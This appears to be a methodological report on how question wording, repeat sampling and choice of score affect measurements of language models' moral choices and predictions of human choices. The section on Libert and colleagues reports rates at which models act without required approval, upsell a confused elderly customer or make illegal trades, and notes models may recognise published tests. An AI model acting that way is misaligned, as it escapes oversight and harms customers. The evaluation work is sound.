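Huang kept the story fixed and changed only the form of the question and answer. The study tested 10 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 established dilemmas. The models ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 1.35 million calls. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused the two veterinary ones.

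Suppose the prompt is "Do you approve of reporting her?" and the model answers "yes". The model may favour reporting, or it may tend to choose the word "yes" or whichever answer the prompt lists first. Also asking "Do you oppose reporting her?" helps to distinguish these explanations. If the model answers "yes" to the first question in 70% of runs and to the second in 60%, it supports reporting 70% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. The average, 55%, is a choice share in which the bias toward "yes" cancels out. The difference, 30 percentage points, measures that bias.

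The prompt's closing instruction, "Answer only with yes or no", always puts "yes" first, so the 0.30 may also include a pull towards the first answer. Huang therefore repeated both questions with "no or yes". Call the difference between the approve and oppose wordings *d*<sub>yes</sub> when "yes" comes first and *d*<sub>no</sub> when "no" does. Then

$$\text{word effect} = \frac{d_{yes} + d_{no}}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_{yes} - d_{no}}{2}$$

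The effects range from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a *d*<sub>yes</sub> of −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. It strongly favored the word "no" and somewhat favored the last answer. The model would therefore appear to oppose most of these actions if a study asked only "Do you approve?" and to support them if it asked only "Do you oppose?"

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which. This showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whatever its label or position. But the size of this bias depends on how the researcher reverses the question. When the study reversed the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the confidence intervals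 included zero.

To compare the effect of question form with repeat noise, Huang used ratings instead of yes–no answers. Models rated how acceptable an action was in 24 versions of the question, which varied the wording, the length and direction of the scale, and which of the two actions the model rated. Average ratings differ between versions partly because each average comes from a limited number of runs. Huang estimated that part from the spread of repeated runs within each version and subtracted it. Repeat noise accounted for 9.8% of the variance between versions in the median configuration and at most 27.9% in any configuration. The share may be different for yes–no answers.

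More repeats can't make up for a lack of wordings. Suppose a researcher averages a model's answers over *K* wordings with *n* runs each. If the wordings are a fair sample of the ones she could have used, the variance of that average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{wording}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{repeat}}{K\,n}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variance between wordings and the variance between runs of the same wording. Extra runs shrink only the second term. At Huang's median, even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard deviation between versions by just 5%. In 40% of the cases where Huang repeated a rating question, every repeat gave the same rating, even at temperature 1. A thousand runs of one wording can measure the model's answer to that wording very precisely and still be far from its average answer across wordings.

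Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it. About 97.5% of the replies committed to one of the two actions, and two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. This worked far better than the sorting of free-text replies in the Reddit study, probably because Huang's prompts named two actions and asked the model to choose one, whereas the Reddit prompt contained only the post.

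### When rewording changes nearly everything

Libert and colleagues tested models that act as software agents and must decide whether to take a particular action. In one of three scenarios, an agent at an industrial site can stop a chemical leak without waiting for the approval its instructions require. In another, it can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The study measures how often each model takes the action and has no human answers for comparison.

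The study tested nine models on five paraphrases and five levels of stakes per scenario, with 100 runs for each combination. At a single level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed by 99 percentage points between the paraphrases with the highest and lowest rates. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. If all five paraphrases had the same true rate, repeat noise would typically spread the observed rates over 12 points or less. The 99-point gap is the largest of 15 for that model, but picking the largest can't explain its size.

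An appendix uses the older insider-trading scenario, with 300 runs per version. Some versions only changed the name of the company, the manager or the software tools, while others went as far as a complete rewrite. Between versions, Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trades varied by up to 88.7 points, Mistral Small's by 71.3, DeepSeek V3.1's by 70.7 and Qwen3's by 48.7. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS never made the trade in any version. They may be robust to rewording, or they may have learned in training to recognise a published test. Libert and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

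Results varied much less between repeated batches. Batches of 300 runs with the same prompt and temperature differed by 3–10 percentage points. Much of that is sampling error, since each batch has a standard error of up to 2.9 points.

Libert and colleagues wrote the paraphrases to keep every morally relevant feature the same. But fully rewriting a long scenario can shift its emphasis without the writer noticing. Giving both versions to human respondents would show whether people treat them as the same dilemma. Paraphrasing may also have smaller effects for short prompts like the porter's, because there is less to reword.

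### Measuring repeat noise and wording noise separately

The smallest useful design needs four runs per item. Bellibatlu and colleagues send the model each item twice in each of two wordings. They measure how often runs with the same wording agree and how often runs with different wordings agree, and take the difference as the effect of rewording.

For a two-option item this difference has a simple form. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the model's choice shares for A under the two wordings. Then

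$$\text{disagreement between wordings} - \text{average disagreement within wordings} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

If a model chooses an option in 92% of runs with one wording and 70% with another, two runs with different wordings disagree 33.2% of the time, and two runs with the same wording disagree 28.4% of the time on average. The 22-point change in choice share therefore adds fewer than five flips per hundred items. A flip rate close to the noise floor doesn't show that rewording left the choice shares unchanged, particularly when the model's answers often vary between repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference between the two rates when agreement between repeats is below 90%.

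A study of choice shares needs more wordings and more runs:

1. Write at least five wordings of the prompt and have people check that they ask the same question. Balance the order and labels of the options within each wording.
2. Run every wording many times at a fixed temperature, each time in a new conversation. Mix the wordings in time, because a provider can change a model without changing its name, as happened during Huang's study.
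3. Count choices, refusals and unreadable replies separately.
4. For each item, compute the choice share under each wording and the variance *s*² between those shares.
5. Subtract the variance that repeat noise alone would produce, using the formula from Libert and colleagues:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{wording} = s^2 - \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average share over the wordings and *n* is the number of runs per wording. The result will be negative on some items by chance. Libert and colleagues set such values to zero before averaging, which makes wording noise look larger than it is. Averaging over all items with the negative values included avoids this.

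Suppose five wordings of the porter prompt, with 100 runs each, give choice shares of 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.88. The average is 0.86 and *s*² is 0.00945. Repeat noise accounts for 0.86 × 0.14 / 100 = 0.0012, which leaves 0.0082 for wording. As standard deviations, repeat noise is about 3.5 percentage points and wording noise about 9. Two wordings picked at random would typically differ by around 13 points (9 × √2) before any repeat noise. If adding a nurse persona to one wording moves the share by five points, an ordinary rewording of the same prompt would often move it more.

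## Scoring predictions of single choices

Suppose the researcher has settled on a wording and wants to know how well the model predicts individual people's choices. She gives the model a few details about each of ten respondents to the porter survey, and it outputs a probability that the person would report the colleague (action A). The model's predicted choice is the action with a probability above one half.

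| Person | Actual choice | Forecast for A | Predicted choice | Probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | A | 0.90 |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | A | 0.80 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | A | 0.80 |
| 4 | A | 0.70 | A | 0.70 |
| 5 | A | 0.60 | A | 0.60 |
| 6 | A | 0.40 | B | 0.40 |
| 7 | B | 0.60 | A | 0.40 |
| 8 | B | 0.70 | A | 0.30 |
| 9 | B | 0.30 | B | 0.70 |
| 10 | B | 0.20 | B | 0.80 |

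### Five scores for the same ten answers

Accuracy is the proportion of predicted choices that match the actual ones. Here it is 7 out of 10, or 0.70.

The F1 score looks at one action at a time. For A, it combines precision (5 of the 7 people predicted to pick A did so) with recall (the model found 5 of the 6 people who picked A):

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

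The F1 score is 0.77 for A and 0.57 for B. Weighted F1 averages the two in proportion to how many people chose each action, so it is 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.69. Macro F1 is the unweighted average, 0.67.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. People picked A 60% of the time and the model predicted it 70% of the time, so if the two were unrelated they would still agree in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of cases. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the model covers:

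$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} = 0.35$$

Log loss and the Brier score use the last column of the table, and for both a lower value is better. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to what person *i* actually chose, then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln q_i = 0.50, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-q_i)^2 = 0.17$$

Some papers add up the squared errors for both actions, which doubles the Brier score to 0.34.

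Comparing the model with two other forecasters shows what each score rewards. One predicts the same choices as the model but always assigns them a 99% probability. The other uses only the fact that 60% of people report, so it forecasts a 0.60 probability of reporting for everyone.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Kappa | Log loss | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
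| Same choices, always 99% sure | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 for A every time | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Accuracy, F1 and kappa depend only on the top choice, so they give the overconfident forecaster and the model the same scores. Log loss and the Brier score reward well-judged probabilities, and both rank the overconfident forecaster below the one that uses no information about individuals. Log loss is harsher than the Brier score because a single forecast of 0 for something that then happens makes it infinite.

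When the forecast comes from repeated runs, a model that picks A in all 100 runs has a choice share of exactly 1 for A, which leaves a probability of 0 for the other action. A common fix is to add one imaginary answer for each action, which changes A's share from 100 out of 100 to 101 out of 102. A choice share counts as a forecast only if the prompt asked the model to predict the human's choice.

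Weighted F1 penalizes a forecaster for always predicting the majority answer. The forecaster that always predicts A is right 60% of the time, but its weighted F1 is only 0.45 because its F1 for B is zero. With evenly split labels, always giving the same letter scores 0.50 on accuracy and 0.33 on weighted F1, while a coin toss scores about 0.50 on both. A model can therefore have a weighted F1 below 0.50 because it favors one letter, even if its predictions are no less accurate than a coin toss.

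### The best possible accuracy without personal information

Suppose a share *p* of people pick A, and a model that can't tell them apart predicts A with probability *q* for each of them. Its expected accuracy is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

This is a straight line in *q*, so the best *q* is always 0 or 1. The model should predict A every time if *p* is above one half and never if *p* is below it. Its accuracy is then the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is the human ceiling for scores that reward only the top choice. Russo and colleagues call this quantity the "consensus level" of each of their Reddit dilemmas, and it runs from 0.5 to 1.

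Under the Brier score, the best forecast is instead the true share, *p*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *q* is now the forecast probability of A. Even the best forecast therefore has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for the porter.

The limit on accuracy depends heavily on which dilemmas a researcher chooses. If 60%, 35%, 70% and 25% of people pick A on four contested dilemmas, the majority shares are 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and the limit for the set is their average, 67.5%. On four easier dilemmas, where 95%, 10%, 90% and 5% pick A, the limit is 92.5%. A model with 65% accuracy is within three points of the limit on the contested set, but on the easy set it does far worse than someone who knows only which option most people pick. The limit for all eight dilemmas together is 80%.

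When a dilemma has more than two options, a model without personal information can match at most the share of people who chose the most popular one, which can be quite low. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to 307 two-option dilemmas. People chose the compromise about 36% of the time, more often than the reframed option. If every dilemma split like the average, and neither original action beat the compromise, such a model could match no more than about 36% of individual answers. The real limit is probably higher, because answers to single dilemmas are likely to be more lopsided than the average. Choi and colleagues reduced the answers to one majority label per dilemma, and with five respondents and four options, two votes can decide the label.

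Personal information can raise the limit, but only if it changes the predicted choice for someone. Suppose half the porter respondents say that rules matter a lot to them, and 85% of these people would report, against 35% of the rest. The overall share is still 60%. A model that knows each person's group can predict A for the first group and B for the second, and will be right 75% of the time. If the groups had reported at 68% and 52% instead, the best prediction would be A for everybody and accuracy would stay at 60%. The Brier score would improve slightly, from 0.240 to 0.234. Personal information may therefore appear useless in a study that measures only accuracy or F1, even when it is related to what people choose.

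### What UniMoral found

Kumar and Jurgens tested this kind of prediction directly on UniMoral. Each language has 1,464 answers, three for each of 488 scenarios. Three small models had to predict which of two actions a given annotator chose: Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. The prompt contained the scenario, the two actions and one of four kinds of information about the person:

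- the results of the moral questionnaire
- the results of the cultural questionnaire
- the person's description of themselves
- choices the person had made before

When given a self-description, the model was told to think like its writer, pick an action and give no explanation. The scores are weighted F1, in percent. The last column is the average over the six languages, calculated for this report from the published values.

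| Information and model | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Russian | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questionnaire, Phi | 51.1 | 57.4 | 66.4 | 51.1 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 57.9 |
| Moral questionnaire, Llama | 53.4 | 61.6 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 60.0 |
| Moral questionnaire, DeepSeek | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Cultural questionnaire, Phi | 51.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 | 53.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
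| Cultural questionnaire, Llama | 50.6 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| Cultural questionnaire, DeepSeek | 52.5 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 44.3 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Self-description, Phi | 50.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Self-description, Llama | 61.8 | 61.6 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Self-description, DeepSeek | 49.4 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 44.9 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
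| Past choices, Phi | 55.7 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 50.5 | 57.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Past choices, Llama | 51.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| Past choices, DeepSeek | 53.1 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

Averaged over models and languages, predictions score 57.0 with the moral questionnaire, 56.8 with the self-description, 55.3 with past choices and 55.2 with the cultural questionnaire. Kumar and Jurgens report that the moral questionnaire did best, but that performance was "not significantly different from chance". They give no test or p-value for this, and whether it holds depends on what one wants to generalise to. If the three models are a sample of all models, their averages with the moral questionnaire (57.9, 60.0 and 53.1) differ from 50 with a p-value of about 0.08, so three models are too few to show that models in general do better than chance.

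For Llama with self-descriptions, though, the statement is wrong. Its lowest weighted F1 in any language is 61.6. Because the two actions were chosen about equally often, accuracy can't be lower than weighted F1, so Llama's accuracy was at least about 62%. With 1,464 answers, the standard error for guessing would be 1.3 points, or 2.3 points if the three answers to a scenario count as only one. Even with the larger standard error, 61.6 is about five standard errors above chance, which is too far to be luck after a correction for the 72 scores in the table.

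Llama may have beaten chance without learning anything about the person, by predicting the action that most people prefer. That strategy would be right about 60% of the time if UniMoral's scenarios typically split 60 to 40, and about 75% of the time if they typically split 75 to 25. An accuracy of 64% would require personal information in the first case but would be well below the majority baseline in the second. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so its results fit either case.

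The same gap makes the language differences hard to interpret. The average scores are 59.5 for Spanish, 58.1 for English, 53.0 for Arabic and 52.0 for Hindi. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that scarcer training data and linguistic complexity explain the lower scores, which is plausible. But the Arabic- and Hindi-speaking annotators may also have disagreed more with each other, which would have lowered any model's score.

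The paper concludes that contextual cues such as moral values and self-descriptions "greatly enhance performance". This claim covers several tasks, including predicting which ethical principle lay behind a choice and which factor, such as emotions or the law, mattered most to the person. None of these experiments had a condition without personal information, so the results can only show whether one kind of information works better than another. The averages differ by less than two points for action prediction and by more on the other tasks. For contributing factors, self-descriptions average 29.3 and the cultural questionnaire 19.9, mostly because Llama did very badly with the questionnaire. For ethical principles, past choices did best, with 35.4 against 32.7 for both moral values and self-descriptions. The claim therefore has some support only if it means that the choice of cue can matter.

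### Stronger models

UniMoral's three models were small even when the paper came out, and larger ones might make better use of personal information. Dickerson and colleagues tested this with eight larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, though newer models have since overtaken them. Each model was given 20 of a person's 40 choices in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues and had to predict the other 20.

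Average accuracy was 58.6% without the examples and 58.4% with them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.8 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 5.6. In the version of the survey where people could also flip a coin, no model got above 55%.

The 20 choices did contain usable information, as the researchers found when they fitted two small conventional programs separately to each person's set of 20. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions about the patients, correctly predicted 76.6% of the remaining choices, and a small neural network predicted 82.4%. In text classification, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) similarly improved BERT's predictions of individual annotators' moral labels by giving this older and much smaller language model an extra layer for each annotator. Such methods need earlier choices or labels from the same person, so they can't make predictions for a newcomer.

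The gap between 58% and 82% doesn't isolate the value of knowing the individual, because a program fitted to one person's choices also learns preferences that most people share, probably including those for younger patients and lighter drinkers. Each respondent saw different pairs, so there is no majority answer per pair to compare with. A single program fitted to everyone's first 20 choices could serve as the baseline instead. If it also reached 80%, personal information would explain little of the gap.

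Personal information did improve predictions on Reddit. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) studied the eight most frequent commenters on "Am I the Asshole", who had each given between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts. GPT-4o predicted whether a person found the poster's behaviour acceptable, with five examples in the prompt. In the most elaborate version, a language model first summarised which values the person had put ahead of others in past comments, and the prompt included the five summaries closest to the new conflict. About 45% of the test cases were classed as controversial, meaning that fewer than 70% of commenters agreed with the majority. The scores are macro F1.

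| Examples in the prompt | All posts | Controversial posts |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's comments | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| The person's own comments, picked at random | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's own comments on similar posts | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The person's value trade-offs in similar conflicts | 78.1 | 60.6 |

GPT-4o scores 72.2 with examples from other people, so most of its success doesn't depend on knowing the individual. The person's own history raises the score by up to six points, and by eight on controversial posts, where there is more room for personal differences. Part of the gain may come from learning how often someone blames the poster, which two of the eight commenters did in under 8% of their verdicts. For these two, randomly chosen comments of their own raised the score on all posts from 64.5 to 73.3, and the value trade-offs did no better (73.1). On controversial posts, the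 trade-offs raised their score further, from 59.6 to 64.2.

Eight extremely active commenters aren't typical of other people, and few studies will have two thousand earlier verdicts from each participant. This study also lacks a majority baseline, even though Lee and Goldwasser used the level of agreement on each post to decide which posts were controversial. The baseline can't be estimated from the 70% threshold, which limits accuracy, because the scores are macro F1. Always answering "acceptable" would be right about 66% of the time on this data and have a macro F1 of about 40.

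Predictions may also depend on how much of a person's profile the prompt includes. The moral-questionnaire prompt that Kumar and Jurgens print for a related task lists all six of a person's values in order of importance. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) found that advice fitted a person's values better when the model received only the values relevant to the question instead of the full profile. Their stated aim is "not to predict user choices", so whether this approach also improves predictions still needs to be tested.

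Neither the kidney study nor the Reddit study establishes whether personal information helps beyond the majority choice. To find out, a researcher could score four forecasts on the same held-out answers:

1. the majority choice among the other respondents to that item
2. the model with no personal information
3. the model with the right person's information
4. the model with the information of someone picked at random

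The difference between the third and fourth forecasts measures the effect of having the right person's details, since the length and form of the prompt stay the same. Comparing the third with the first shows whether the model is worth using. UniMoral already has the data for this. Its scenarios are the same in all six languages, so researchers can compare each annotator's choice with 17 others. On an item that splits 60 to 40 in every language, the majority of those 17 would match a single person's answer about 56% of the time. This is four points below the 60% limit because the majority in a sample of 17 sometimes differs from the majority in the population.

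## Measuring the distance between choice shares

To test whether a model reproduces the 60 to 40 human split over the porter, a researcher compares the model's choice shares with the human ones. Suppose the model picks "report her" (A) in 80% of runs and "say nothing" (B) in 20%. Its share of A is 20 percentage points above the human share, but the common formulas give scores for this gap that range from 0.02 to 0.20.

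### The common formulas

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of people who pick option *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* the model's share. Total variation, the measure from the German debates, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \frac{0.2 + 0.2}{2} = 0.20$$

With two options, A and B, each set of shares sums to 1, so the model and human shares differ by the same amount on B as on A. Total variation distance therefore equals the absolute difference between the model's share for A and the human share for A.

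Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios of shares:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} = 0.105$$

This divergence is the extra log loss from forecasting people's answers with the model's shares instead of their own. Putting the model first gives 0.092 instead. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it has base 2, and its value in bits is 1.44 times its value in nats.

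Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the asymmetry. It takes the average of the two sets of shares, *m*, which is 70/30 here, and measures how far each set lies from it:

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m) = 0.024$$

Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares:

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} = 0.156$$

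Finally, 1-Wasserstein distance treats the options as points on a scale. It is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where movement is the share moved times the number of steps it moves. In this example, 20% of the answers move one step, so the distance is again 0.20.

| Measure | 60/40 against 80/20 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference, total variation, 1-Wasserstein | 0.20 | 1 |
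| KL, people first | 0.105 nats (0.151 bits) | infinite |
| KL, model first | 0.092 nats (0.132 bits) | infinite |
| JS divergence | 0.024 nats (0.035 bits) | 0.69 nats (1 bit) |
| JS distance (square root) | 0.155 from nats, 0.187 from bits | 0.83 or 1 |
| Hellinger | 0.156 | 1 |

The abbreviation "JSD" can stand for any of the four Jensen–Shannon numbers in this table. Kostikova and colleagues use it for the divergence, while *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) uses it for the distance. A reader who compares scores across papers has to check whether each paper takes the square root and which logarithm base it uses.

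Some studies subtract the divergence from 1 and call the result agreement. For the porter, that gives 0.965 when divergence is measured in bits, which looks nearly perfect even though the model is 20 points off. JS divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so moderate gaps look tiny. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) encountered this problem when it compared models with human experts in a security survey. Agreement looked high under JS divergence but was consistently lower under a chi-square distance. The paper warns that the high figure doesn't mean the models reproduced the experts' proportions.

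*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surveys on religion in Asia and reported both JS divergence and Hellinger distance. When two sets of shares are fairly close, JS divergence in nats is almost exactly the square of Hellinger distance (0.0242 and 0.0243 for the porter), so the two measures will nearly always agree, and reporting both does little to check either.

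For two-option dilemmas, the absolute difference between the model's and humans' choice shares is usually the best measure because it can be read directly in percentage points. Moral Machine data have too few answers per scenario for this comparison, so researchers instead use the Euclidean distance between the model's and humans' attribute effects.

### When the model never picks an option

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collects inequalities that link measures like these. One of the best known states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so if KL is 0.105 nats, the gap is at most 23 percentage points. KL can still be large when the gap is small. If 1% of people pick B and the model never does, the gap is one point, but the KL divergence is infinite when the human shares are the first argument.

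This happens often, because many models give the same answer on every run. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) uses JS divergence partly for this reason. JS stays finite because the average *m* includes every option that the humans or the model picked.

Suppose a model picks A in all 100 runs and people split 60 to 40. Researchers who use KL divergence, as some have on trolley problems, have to replace the model's zero share for B with a small number. This is called smoothing, and the number they choose then largely determines the score.

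| Treatment of the model's zero | KL, people first (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | infinite |
| Add one imaginary answer for each action | 1.18 |
| Add half an imaginary answer for each action | 1.45 |
| Replace it with one in a million | 4.85 |
| Replace it with one in ten billion | 8.54 |

Each time the replacement shrinks by a factor of ten, the score rises by about 0.4 × ln 10 = 0.92. The score also depends on the number of runs. With one imaginary answer added per action, a model that always picks A scores 0.37 after 10 runs, 1.18 after 100 and 2.09 after 1,000, although its behaviour doesn't change.

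One such item can also dominate an average. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between A and B on each of 20 dilemmas. The model splits 80 to 20 on 19 of them and always picks A on the last. If its zero share for B is replaced with one in ten billion, the last dilemma accounts for 81% of the total KL. A paper that reports an average KL should therefore state its smoothing rule and give the result under at least one other rule.

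### Ordered answers

Wasserstein distance differs from total variation only when there are more than two options, and it makes sense only when the options have an order. Suppose people rate how likely they would be to report the colleague, and two models' predicted ratings each differ from the human ratings by 20 points of total variation.

| | Certainly | Probably | Probably not | Certainly not | Total variation | 1-Wasserstein |
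|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Model 1 moves a fifth of the answers from "certainly" to "probably", while Model 2 moves them to "certainly not". Only Wasserstein distance scores the two models differently. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) used it for US opinion polls because most of the answer scales were ordered. The paper divided the distance by its largest possible value, the number of options minus one, which here gives 0.07 for Model 1 and 0.20 for Model 2.

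The calculation assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size. For options with no order, such as the forum's five verdicts, the result would depend on how the researcher numbered them.

The choice of distance measure can change a study's main finding. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 59 survey questions about economics, each with four ordered answers. They ran each model in its base form, trained only to continue text, and in its post-trained form, also trained to act as an assistant. Their baseline was a guess of 25% for every option. The base models' answers beat this baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but the same answers beat it in only 11 on total variation. The base models often put too much weight on a wrong answer, but it was usually next to the right one.

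The method used to obtain the shares made an even larger difference. When the post-trained models answered as individual respondents, their average total variation from people was between 0.37 and 0.46, much worse than the 0.27 of the uniform guess. When the same models stated the percentages directly, the average fell to between 0.19 and 0.29.

### The score can reverse the ranking

Even with two options, different scores can give different rankings of how close models are to people. In this example, people split 60 to 40, and accuracy is the expected proportion of respondents whose answer the model matches.

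| Model | Accuracy | Absolute difference | KL, people first | KL, model first | JS divergence | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Always picks A | 0.60 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.51 | 0.164 | 0.47 |
| Picks A 10% of the time | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.148 | 0.39 |

The model that always picks A has the best accuracy, and the coin-flipper has the smallest distance on every measure. Both results are correct. The first model is more useful to someone who asks once and wants the answer most people would give. The coin-flipper comes closer to the spread of human answers only because people are divided here. It would produce the same shares for a dilemma on which most people agree, such as one about murder. A model can therefore lower its distance on contested items by spreading its choices across the options.

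The last two rows show that the distances also disagree with each other. One model picks A only 10% of the time, so it usually gives the minority answer, and the other always picks A. The absolute difference puts the first model farther from people. JS divergence, Hellinger distance and KL with people first put it closer, because they heavily penalise the second model for never choosing an option that 40% of people chose. KL with the model first agrees with the absolute difference. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that swapping the two distributions in KL could change a study's conclusion, and here the swap changes which model is closer to people.

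A researcher who computes all of these scores and reports the one with the clearest improvement can make almost any prompt change look like a gain. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the score before they see the data, based on whether their question is about single answers or the whole split.

### Distance that comes from sampling alone

Suppose two sources both pick A with probability *p*, and each gives *n* answers. The difference between their observed shares of A averages zero, but the absolute value of that difference averages more than zero.

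The difference between the observed shares has a standard deviation of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. So

$$E\,|\hat p - \hat q| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and 30 answers each, two identical sources will on average appear 10 points apart.

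JS divergence has the same problem. For a small gap δ between two-option shares, it is approximately δ²/(8*p*(1 − *p*)). When the sources are identical, δ² averages 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Dividing one by the other makes *p* cancel:

$$E[JS] \approx \frac{2p(1-p)/n}{8p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{4n}\ \text{nats}$$

With *k* options this becomes (*k* − 1)/(4*n*), so a question with five possible verdicts has four times the bias of one with two.

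| Answers from each source | Absolute difference, both 50/50 | JS divergence (nats) | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.0025 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.013 |

As with small groups of respondents, adding dilemmas doesn't remove the bias. It only makes the inflated average more precise.

The bias is most misleading when conditions have different numbers of runs. For example, a study might have 100 respondents per dilemma, 200 runs with a plain prompt and 20 with a persona prompt. Even if the model's underlying choice probabilities match an even human split under both prompts, the plain prompt will appear 5 points from people on average and the persona prompt 10. A reader could wrongly conclude that the persona makes the model less human.

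### Dealing with the bias

The easiest remedy is to use the same number of runs and the same respondents in every condition. The bias is then similar across conditions and mostly cancels when researchers compare them. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applied this idea to written replies. The study drew one model reply for each human reply, which gave some prompts more replies than others, so it repeated the analysis with a fixed two or four per prompt. It also split one model's replies at random and compared the halves. The resulting changes ranged from −0.009 to 0.015, so the measure can't distinguish changes that small from noise.

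Equal numbers don't show whether a single distance is larger than chance would produce. For that, the researcher can simulate a null, meaning the distances that would occur if the model matched people exactly:

1. For each dilemma, take the human shares as the truth for both sides.
2. Draw as many simulated human answers and simulated model answers as the study really had.
3. Compute the distance on each dilemma and average over dilemmas.
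4. Repeat a few thousand times and compare the observed average with the simulated ones.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) instead uses real answers, splitting the human data in half 2,000 times and computing the Wasserstein distance between the halves each time. This needs no assumptions about how people answer, but the resulting range of distances is too easy for the model to fall within, as with any uncorrected split-half ceiling.

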